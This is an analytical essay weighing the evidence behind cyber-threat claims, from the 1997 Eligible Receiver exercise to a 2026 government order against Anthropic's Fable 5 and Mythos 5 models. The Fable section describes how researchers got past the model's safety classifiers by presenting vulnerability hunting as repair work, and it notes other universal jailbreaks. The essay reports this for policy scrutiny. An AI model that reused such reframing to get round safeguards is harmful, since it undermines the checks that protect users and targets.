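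Minihan wanted more money for this work, so his alarm proves little. Hamre's change of mind is better evidence, since he had been inclined to dismiss the subject and had now seen the records. But Minihan had edited the briefing. Sare had written in his draft that the team had cracked the password of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Minihan told him to remove that to avoid annoying a four-star general.

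The public heard broader claims with less evidence. At the 1998 hearing Minihan said the exercise had shown what attackers could do with publicly available tools to parts of the defence and "national information infrastructure". He did not mention that the claim about defence rested on real break-ins, while the claim about national infrastructure rested on a game. He also suggested that the government consider adding such threats to its definition of weapons of mass destruction. Hamre told the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that America's infrastructure was "wide open to disruption".

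Martelle writes that the exercise sped up plans for a scale of alert levels for computer networks, modelled on the one for conventional war. In December 1998 the Pentagon set up its first joint command for defending networks. Campbell led it and reported directly to the deputy secretary. After several reorganisations, the command became part of US Cyber Command, which Rudd now leads.

### The critics

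George Smith made the case against the Pentagon in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1998. He complained that the government offered no proof "other than its say-so" and that most of the experts either worked for the government or sold security products, though he did not deny that there might be a problem.

The 911 scenario was one of the few details Smith could examine, and he called it "bogus". The NSA team had imagined sending a mass email saying that the 911 system had failed, and assumed that readers would panic, call 911 and overload it. Smith replied that people would hear of a real failure on television first, that many internet users could recognize a hoax, and that many city residents who relied on 911 were not online. He was right that this part of the scenario rested on a guess about how the public would behave, and skill at hacking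 doesn't make such a guess reliable.

The team's ability to take down the power grid was harder to judge. In a July 1998 speech, Hamre said that the Pentagon had not let the team take down the power system, but "we made them prove that they knew how to do it". He did not say who judged the proof or what it consisted of, so it could have been anything from a whiteboard talk to a takeover of a copy of a utility's computers. John Gilligan, who ran information systems at the Energy Department, told the Los Angeles Times in 1999 that the danger was usually overstated and that an attack on the scale of Pearl Harbor would take "a lot of inside information".

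Smith also traced the source of a figure that officials often quoted, 250,000 attacks on Pentagon computers in 1995. The Pentagon had received about 500 reports that year. One of its agencies believed that staff reported only 0.2% of intrusions, so it multiplied the number of reports by 500. If the reporting rate was 1%, the same reports would imply 50,000 intrusions. At the 1998 hearing the committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, correctly called the figure an estimate. But George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, said that a study had found that defence systems "were attacked a quarter of a million times".

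The Pentagon defended its secrecy by saying it had to protect sensitive information. That was a fair reason to withhold a list of unrepaired flaws in the summer of 1997, but it became weaker with time. The 1999 study of military computing listed the types of weakness the team had used and stated that the attack on national infrastructure was simulated. Hamre could have said the same in his speeches a year earlier without helping an attacker. Smith wanted the threat assessed by an independent group with no financial ties to the security industry. Such a group could have examined the secret records on the public's behalf.

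### What the records added

Sare requested the documents that the Archive published in 2018. Campbell, who had by then retired, obtained an edited video in which Sare and his chief targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, describe the attack. Abernethy says that the defenders were "on the run by the third day" and that the team used only about 30% of what it had prepared. The video matches Kaplan's account of the attack's speed and the off-the-shelf tools. But both men were on the attacking side, so the video adds detail to the Red Team's story but can't independently confirm it.

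The Department of Defense's slides, *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, are more useful in this respect because they record repairs that a purely imaginary attack would not have required. The last briefing they mark as completed was on 2 July, more than three weeks after the attack began, and systems were still being restored then. The NSA had passed on 80% of its list of vulnerabilities and expected to pass on the rest by 1 August. Specialists had visited or were due to visit the National Military Command Center, the Defense Logistics Agency and the commands for the Pacific, special operations, space and transport.

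The slides don't confirm Kaplan's statement that the team penetrated "the entire defense establishment's network". Help for six organisations suggests a wide problem, but it doesn't prove that the team got into all six, let alone everything else. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* repeats Kaplan's phrase almost word for word, so it hardly counts as a second source. The slides' agenda has an item called "What happened?", but the government withheld 13 of the 26 pages completely, and none of the legible pages covers that item.

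The released memos also show that the exercise was limited as a rehearsal for war. Major General Michael Byron complained in his *Observation Report* that the organisers had designed it for intelligence gathering and tactical responses. When his policy staff tried to explain what a strategic attack by a foreign state would mean, others dismissed this as irrelevant. He also noted how hard it was to tell a series of crimes from an attack on the country, a distinction that affects whether the police or the military should respond.

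In February 2021 the National Security Archive published the exercise's Final Observation Report. Its summary, *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)*, highlights that the technical staff was shrinking while the area it had to defend was growing. The slides and memos from 2018 leave out the figures a sceptic would want most, such as how many systems the team attacked and how many attacks failed. They also contain no evidence for Hamre's claim about the power grid.

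Missing details can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate what hackers can do. Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, told Sobczak that when hackers cripple a military exercise too quickly, the organisers often restart it with restrictions on the hackers. A reader of the final report may then underestimate what the hackers could have done.

### Solar Sunrise and Moonlight Maze

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq, hackers broke into military computers. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise. According to *Nervous System*, a column by the consultancy BRG, people commonly assumed that Saddam Hussein was behind it, but a member of the NSA's Red Team who had planned a similar attack disagreed because this one seemed too disjointed. The intruders turned out to be two young hackers in California, directed by a teenager in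 Israel, who had routed their attack through the United Arab Emirates. Tenet said that they reached logistics, administration and accounting systems but no classified ones.

Another of Kaplan's stories calls for caution for the same reason. During Eligible Receiver, the Red Team came across real intruders with French internet addresses, and Kaplan concludes that foreign spies were already inside the networks. The intruders may well have been spies, but a French address shows only that their traffic passed through France.

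A briefing by the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Solar Sunrise "confirmed" the findings of Eligible Receiver. It did confirm some of them: the military had no effective warning system, its tools for detecting intruders were inadequate, and legal questions remained open. Smith thought the affair trivial and quoted an analyst who compared it to a "kid walking into the Pentagon cafeteria". That is a fair description of the damage, but amateurs rarely get into well-defended networks, so their success is strong evidence that these were badly defended. This evidence also came from real intruders, not from the agency that had made the original claim.

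Moonlight Maze was more serious. Hackers apparently based in Russia had spent more than a year copying data from unclassified government computers, including missile guidance programs. The Los Angeles Times wrote that this "proved the case" that Eligible Receiver had made in theory. The intrusions proved that skilled foreigners could get in and stay in, but nobody reported that they had cut off power or disrupted a military command.

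Setting up the task force was therefore reasonable. The officials who made the decision had seen the evidence, and by December 1998 they also had Solar Sunrise as further evidence. Better passwords, intrusion detection and a commander responsible for the problem cost little compared with a war fought on unreliable networks, and were worth having even if the Red Team had exaggerated. Waiting until outsiders could check the records would have taken about 20 years. The claims about power grids and weapons of mass destruction did not deserve the same trust, because the team had never attacked a power company and neither intrusion had tested one.

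## June 2026: two AI models are withdrawn over evidence the public could not see

On 12 June 2026, the day after Warner spoke, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. The immediate cause was a paper by Amazon researchers that officials and Anthropic had read but the public had not.

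Fable and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 only to its partners in Project Glasswing. Fable, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. A less capable model answered the blocked requests instead. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) cites James Wilson, a technology editor, who pointed out that this arrangement works only if the safeguards hold. A method that defeated all of them would give every Fable customer the abilities of Mythos 5.

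### From a research paper to a ban

In the week Fable was released, Amazon researchers testing it found a way to get it to do security work it had first refused to do. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

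In that version, the government learned of the problem almost by accident. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*). If so, officials may already have had doubts about Fable.

On Friday, after a meeting of senior White House officials and several tense calls with Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 pm both models were offline.

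Lutnick's letter gave legal grounds for the restrictions but few facts. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists two grounds. One was a power to control emerging technologies, which the Commerce Department had never used, according to an expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other was a rule about goods that might end up with military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick "gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

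The procedure didn't require him to. He used an "is informed" letter, which the Harvard Law Review describes as a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. S&P Global (2026) reported that this one had no interagency review. Officials from several parts of the government joined Friday's calls, but nobody outside the Commerce Department had to sign a statement that the evidence was good enough.

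### Two accounts of the same Friday

Anthropic gave its side that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Most officials spoke anonymously, to Politico or to Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, gave a public account on X. Uren relays the officials' claim about a request to delay the launch.

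| Point | Anthropic and people close to it | Officials and people close to them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | The company told the government about the release several times, and nobody objected | The administration asked for a delay, and Anthropic declined |
| Friday's calls | A call at 1 pm gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down | Officials spent hours asking the company to act, and ordered the controls as a last resort |
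| Evidence | The government offered only "verbal evidence", and the letter gave no specifics | A trusted partner had reported a jailbreak, the NSA had looked at it, and officials felt they had "proof" |
| What the finding showed | A few known, minor flaws that other public models could also find | A way to reach parts of Mythos that threatened national security |
| Anthropic's response | It tried to clear up what it took to be a misunderstanding | It refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and showed a "lack of seriousness" |

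Some of these differences may be small. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked to speak to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at about noon, that the company offered other executives while they waited, and that he was on the phone within an hour and a quarter. Officials could have spent some time talking to Anthropic before the call that set the deadline, and phone records would show how much. Neither side disputes that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the models before it issued the order, or that Anthropic refused.

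The phrase "verbal evidence" can mislead, because Anthropic said in the same statement that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. Anthropic had therefore probably read the main piece of evidence, but the government had not confirmed this or explained why a jailbreak of that kind endangered the country.

The government may also have known more than Anthropic did. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from CNAS, the think tank where Scharre works, mentions reports that researchers at several companies had jailbroken Fable. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one jailbreak. The case against Fable was much stronger than the Amazon paper alone if each company had broken the safeguards in its own way, but the calls added almost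 nothing if the companies were all passing on Amazon's result. Neither Axios nor CNAS names the companies or says what they had found.

Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to go public, so it had a financial incentive to call the finding minor. But it had also spent months telling people that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and officials who feared the model were partly relying on what the company itself had said.

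The administration had been fighting Anthropic since the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that he denied the order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so a warning that hurt Anthropic also hurt Amazon. Amazon is therefore unlikely to have made the finding up, but its investment is little evidence of how serious the finding was. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Jassy may have intended only a general warning. If that is right, the message changed between Jassy and the Commerce Department, because he had expressed concern about every leading model and the government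 acted against one developer.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, gave the most detailed public description of the paper. Anthropic had sent it to her and asked for her opinion, which she published as *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

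The researchers took open-source programs with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. They asked Fable, Mythos and Opus, another Claude model, to check the code for security problems, and Fable refused. It cooperated when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, in several manual steps. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, because defenders need to find, fix and test flaws in this way every day.

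In its first statement, Anthropic said only that the technique had identified vulnerabilities. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that the White House was apparently worried about Fable's ability to produce a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

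These descriptions may all refer to the same scripts, since one way to test a fix is to try the attack it should stop. But producing an exploit goes a step beyond finding a flaw, and Anthropic's statement on the day of the order did not mention the exploit. The AI Daily Brief reported that the researchers had not got working exploit code from Fable. An official who had read the paper could reasonably have thought that Anthropic was playing down its findings.

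Anthropic's description of the flaws as "previously known" also needs qualifying. A model may recognise a famous flaw from its training material, but it can't have memorised one that a researcher has just planted. Finding planted flaws therefore shows some skill at reading code. How much skill it shows depends on how well the researchers hid the flaws, which Moussouris does not say.

### The dispute over the baseline

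The main disagreement is whether what Fable did for the researchers went beyond the baseline. Anthropic said on 12 June that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. In a post on 30 June, it said that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found them. It also said that for the single exploit, every model it tested produced the same demonstration as Fable, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and several other older models.

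If these results are right, an attacker would have gained nothing from what Fable did in the Amazon tests. The results come from the company with the most to lose, and it did not say how many attempts each model needed or whether it told the models where to look. But Amazon and the government had the paper and could quickly rerun the comparison, so a false claim would have been a foolish risk.

Officials instead judged the threat by the model's underlying capability. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters what Fable produced on one occasion, because Amazon had got past the safeguards that were all that separated the public from a model with exceptional hacking skills.

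Amazon's researchers would have seen Fable find these flaws whether the technique unlocked everything Mythos can do or only routine repair work, because much weaker models can find the flaws too. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the result hardly bears on whether the technique gave access to Mythos-level abilities. It does show that a simple change of wording could defeat one of the safeguards, which is a much smaller claim.

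This also weakens Anthropic's argument. Models of different ability can pass the same easy test, so Fable and Haiku might not have done equally well on harder code even though they produced the same demonstration. A better test would apply the technique to programs whose flaws Mythos 5 can find and other models can't, then check whether Fable finds them. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it did not describe a test of this kind.

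Stamos came closest to addressing the point. He told Axios that nobody could give Fable the entire Linux operating system and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. He said that only the Mythos models could, on their own, turn proofs of concept into complete attacks. His opinion of the model is informed, though by Moussouris's account her colleagues had not read the paper.

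Officials had reason to doubt Fable's safeguards even without Amazon's evidence. Anthropic emphasised that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But CNAS notes that Anthropic also reported, in its documentation for Fable, a jailbreak that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed for single exchanges within hours and extended to longer automated tasks within days. Officials had similar reason to doubt the safeguards of GPT-5.5, a competing model, because the institute had found a universal jailbreak for it in six hours. A rule that any bypass justifies withdrawal would have removed GPT-5.5 too.

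### What the outside experts knew

Stamos also organised the open letter that later appeared in the AP's report on the classified-systems claim. It had more than 40 signatures on 14 June and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included security specialists from Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Zoom. They argued that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year", and that other models could do what Amazon had shown. They also argued that the order took good tools from defenders while Chinese models kept improving.

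Signatories who used several of these models at work were well placed to say what GPT-5.5 or Kimi could do, so the letter is good evidence about the baseline. But it is poor evidence about what the paper contained, even with 150 signatures. Many signatories also worked for companies that wanted access to the best models.

That leaves Moussouris, a single reader chosen by Anthropic. She is well qualified and sits on one of the Commerce Department's advisory committees. She also had a settled view of the policy, having spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders from international controls on hacking software. The administration objected to her for a different reason. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Axios the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", which does not answer her description of the experiment. Kahn raises a better objection. A model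 must find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. This is true, but it applies to every model that can repair code.

### How the controls ended

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use it again, writing that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that suitable safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) published extracts from the letter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by 27 June most agencies had cleared Fable, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

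By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was right about the second point. The 99% figure is evidence against the first only for the technique in the paper, and a new rewording might get past the classifier more often.

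A letter from Lutnick reportedly said Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The decision to lift the controls therefore doesn't show who was right about imposing them. Officials may have got a dangerous flaw fixed, or they may have accepted a modest repair and some promises so they could reverse a mistake.

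Government testers could have resolved this. Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public has only Anthropic's account of that finding. In *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Republican senator Ted Budd cited press reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on advanced models, and asked the administration to let it keep publishing them.

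CAISI's view matters more because of what Kessler told the House committee in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI. He did not say that CAISI had examined Fable's safeguards before 12 June. If it had, and found them extraordinarily strong, the order needs further justification. But CAISI's praise may have been more qualified than Anthropic's summary of it.

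### The classified-systems claim as a hidden reason

Officials explained so little that people looked for a secret reason, and Warner's remark about Mythos was the obvious candidate. Zeljković wrote in *Anthropic AI Model Mythos breached classified US systems within hours* that the restrictions came after an NSA warning about breaches of classified systems.

The best evidence for a connection is the NSA's role. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. It also looked at Amazon's findings for the White House. The NSA had tested Mythos on secret systems, and the results probably affected its opinion of the model.

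But the Post gave a different reason for the distrust. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. This dispute explains why the order covered Mythos 5. The jailbreak does not explain that, because partners with access to Mythos 5 had no need to get round Fable's safeguards.

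Later reporting on the test also weakens the connection. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once and Future Fable 4* (2026) quotes a New York Times article in which officials said that NSA red teams had started inside classified systems cut off from the internet. They worked in a "highly tailored environment" that an adversary would be very unlikely to reproduce. Success under those conditions impressed the agency's analysts, but it is a weak argument for taking Fable away from the public. Mowshowitz thinks the garbled quotation "plausibly mattered" to the decision to take Fable offline and keep it offline. He may be right, since officials can misread a quotation, but he names no document or witness.

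In a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Warner wondered whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the order, and mentioned the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The quoted remarks do not mention classified systems.

Another possible secret reason has even less support. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* relays the story but adds that it was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion. If the suspicion was correct, acting quickly was much easier to justify. On the public evidence, though, the most likely explanation is that Amazon's finding triggered the order and that the quarrel over Mythos partners had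 already made the government readier to issue it.

### The senators' questions

Members of Congress began asking for the evidence within a week. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), sent on 18 June, asked for the factual basis of the claimed risk from foreign military intelligence and for an explanation of the technical evaluation. On 4 August Warner and four other Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff, sent the administration nine broader questions. They accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers, but asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

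In questions published by Senator Mark Warner's office, the senators asked how officials decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and how they would tell an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness or an unacceptable capability. They also asked how the government would treat developers with comparable models consistently, which it could hardly do without testing those models against each other. CNAS had recommended similar testing in June, as part of a permanent process in which government specialists reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variations on it and run it against other companies' models. The variations would help show how far the technique could go, since Amazon's test was too easy to establish that.

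The senators asked about rebuttal, including notice to the company, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines for a decision and a way to appeal. In June, Anthropic made its case by phone under a 90-minute deadline and published its detailed comparison with other models 18 days later. A full hearing would be too slow if attackers were already using a jailbreak, and the senators allowed for this by asking what standards would apply in an emergency. One answer would be a short suspension that lapses unless the government's testers confirm the danger.

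Kessler had shown little enthusiasm for new rules when he appeared before the House committee in July. He expected the government to write more rules for the release of advanced models, but when a Republican member questioned his agency's approach, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Another member asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with voluntary testing. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

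## Claude Mythos Preview: what its maker said and what outsiders could test

The officials who acted against Fable judged it largely by the reputation of Mythos. Much of that reputation came from Anthropic, and the public first read about Mythos's hacking skills in a document the company had not meant to release.

### The leak

On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about an unreleased model in a data store that anyone could search. In the draft, the company called the model Claude Mythos and warned of "unprecedented cybersecurity risks". A spokesperson confirmed that the model existed, described it as "a step change" in AI performance, and said that some customers were already trying it.

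The document was real, and its provenance was unusually good. Fortune asked two outside researchers to examine the files, and one of them, Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, counted nearly 3,000 that Anthropic had never published, according to Quartz. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that these included plans for an invitation-only retreat for chief executives. Anthropic blamed "human error" in setting up a publishing tool and closed the file store after Fortune contacted the company.

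The leaked document could be real and still contain false claims. It was a draft press release written to impress the public, so it doesn't merit the extra trust people often give leaks because the writer didn't expect them to be read. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) put the draft's promise of "dramatically higher scores on tests" in the headline, but that promise came from the company that wanted to sell the model. The Decoder also reported that two versions of the post were circulating, identical except that one called the model Mythos and the other Capybara. Anthropic described them as early drafts, and since both came from the company, they count as a single source.

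### The April announcement

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, which had eleven member organisations at first, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* summarises Anthropic's main claims. Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, across every major operating system and web browser. Its examples included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. The most prominent example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let a stranger take complete control of a machine running a common file-sharing service. Anthropic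 said that Mythos had found and exploited it "fully autonomously".

Outsiders could check the showcased flaws almost immediately. Once FreeBSD and OpenBSD had patches, a competent programmer could read the old code, see the mistake, and judge how serious it was. Anthropic withheld the details of other flaws until patches existed, because a public description would have helped attackers. This is normal practice among security researchers, but it meant that outsiders had to take the company's word for its most striking claim, that the model had found thousands of flaws.

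Even a published flaw doesn't show how the model found it. According to Fort, Anthropic's engineers had built a system that ranked files by how exposed they were to attackers, prompted Mythos to look through them, and used a memory-checking tool to confirm crashes. It is fair to say the model worked "autonomously" inside that system, but people had designed the system. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and the human role "isn't clear".

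The restricted release is some evidence for the company's warning, because a company that turns away paying customers probably believes what it says. But the restriction also kept most sceptics from testing the model, and a company gets a lot of free publicity when it calls its product too dangerous to sell.

Policy groups responded before the details were available. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeated the claims about operating systems and browsers as fact, without attributing them to Anthropic. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk requiring urgent action, though it could also cite independent tests.

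### The first outside tests

The most important of those tests came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no product to sell. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One kind is "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

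Each of those tasks isolates one skill, so the institute also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for testing attacks. The Last Ones is the 32-step attack that Mythos completed in 3 of its 10 attempts in April. The institute estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. No other model had finished it, but counting only completions overstates Mythos's lead, because Mythos completed 22 steps on average and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

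The institute gave the model access to a test network and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once someone had given it network access. It also noted that scores were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

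Mythos did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure is poor evidence about how it would handle that equipment.

Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the later version of Mythos Preview, which the institute tested in May, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap of three or more would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons even if both versions really succeeded 45% of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

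The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* correctly reports in its headline that the model cleared all of the institute's simulations, but there were only two, and the model failed one of them in most attempts. The article also reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and that by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both beat the faster trend.

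### A clear gain in exploiting flaws

By June there was enough public evidence for the research group Epoch AI to publish a review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separates two skills that Anthropic had claimed together, finding vulnerabilities and building exploits for them. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of test tasks into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

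Those intervals overlap, and some sceptics had said the two models were equally good. Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement. Several comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and several older tests had become so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Newer tests separated the two models, including ExploitGym, in which models try to exploit 898 real flaws in widely used software.

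The index also has weaknesses. ExploitGym gives the model a description of each flaw and switches off some standard protections, so it measures what an attacker can do after someone has found the flaw. Part of Mythos's lead comes from a test that Anthropic designed, which counts a success if any of eight attempts works, while most of the other tests count only the first attempt. But Mythos also made big jumps in outside tests, including the institute's ranges, so Anthropic's own test can't explain the whole lead.

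A seven-month jump is large, but it gave Glasswing's members only a short head start. If the trend continued at the same pace, other leading models would have caught up by about November, and the restricted release would have offered little protection after that. Glasswing's value therefore depended on how many flaws its members could repair before then.

### An unclear gain in finding them

The obvious sign that Mythos was better at finding flaws is a spike in reported vulnerabilities. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations reported, and the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

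But Glasswing also gave its members up to $100 million in credits to spend on looking for flaws. More searching can find more flaws even with an older model, so a higher count doesn't by itself show that the new model is better. Separating the two effects would require giving an older model the same budget and the same code, and nobody had published such a comparison.

Reports from Glasswing members are similarly hard to use as evidence. Epoch AI does not treat the members as neutral because they all received free credits from Anthropic. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said AI models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it was describing several leading models, including OpenAI's. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers but said the model had found no new classes of flaw.

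Mythos's weakest result came from curl, a code library for transferring data that experts and other AI tools had already searched thoroughly. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems better than earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. However, one heavily inspected program is a harsh test, because a better tool can barely outperform others when almost no flaws are left to find.

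Epoch AI concludes that the gain in finding flaws probably consists of fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. For a small team of volunteers with a long queue of reports, this could be more useful than finding thousands of zero-days.

### What AISLE's small models were shown

Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, tried to reproduce Anthropic's showcase results with small, cheap models. He gave eight models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, told them it handled data from the network, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers a model computes with, and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

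The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight models worked out the whole chain of errors. Another model's output described the code as "robust". Fort concludes that the advantage in AI security comes from the system around a model rather than the model itself. His company built such a system, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the results, objected that Fort had isolated the relevant code, which made the task like finding a needle beside "two pieces of straw" instead of in a haystack. According to Anthropic, Mythos's achievement included finding the relevant code in FreeBSD's huge codebase.

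Fort had said much the same in his article, which said the experiments did not show small models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish. He defends the experiments by arguing that a good system would pick out the suspicious functions first, as Anthropic's did by ranking files. That would work only if the small models could tell bad functions from good ones, and a later test suggests that most couldn't.

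After a reader raised the problem, Fort gave six of the models both the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. An alarm was therefore only 1.5 times as likely for the flawed version as for the repaired one (a likelihood ratio of 1.5), which makes it very weak evidence of a flaw. If one function in a thousand had a serious flaw and the models did equally badly on all of them, a search of a thousand functions would produce about 667 alarms, of which one would be real.

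One model, GPT-OSS-120b, made no mistakes in its six runs. It could search cheaply if it did as well on other code, but six runs on one function are too few to tell whether it would.

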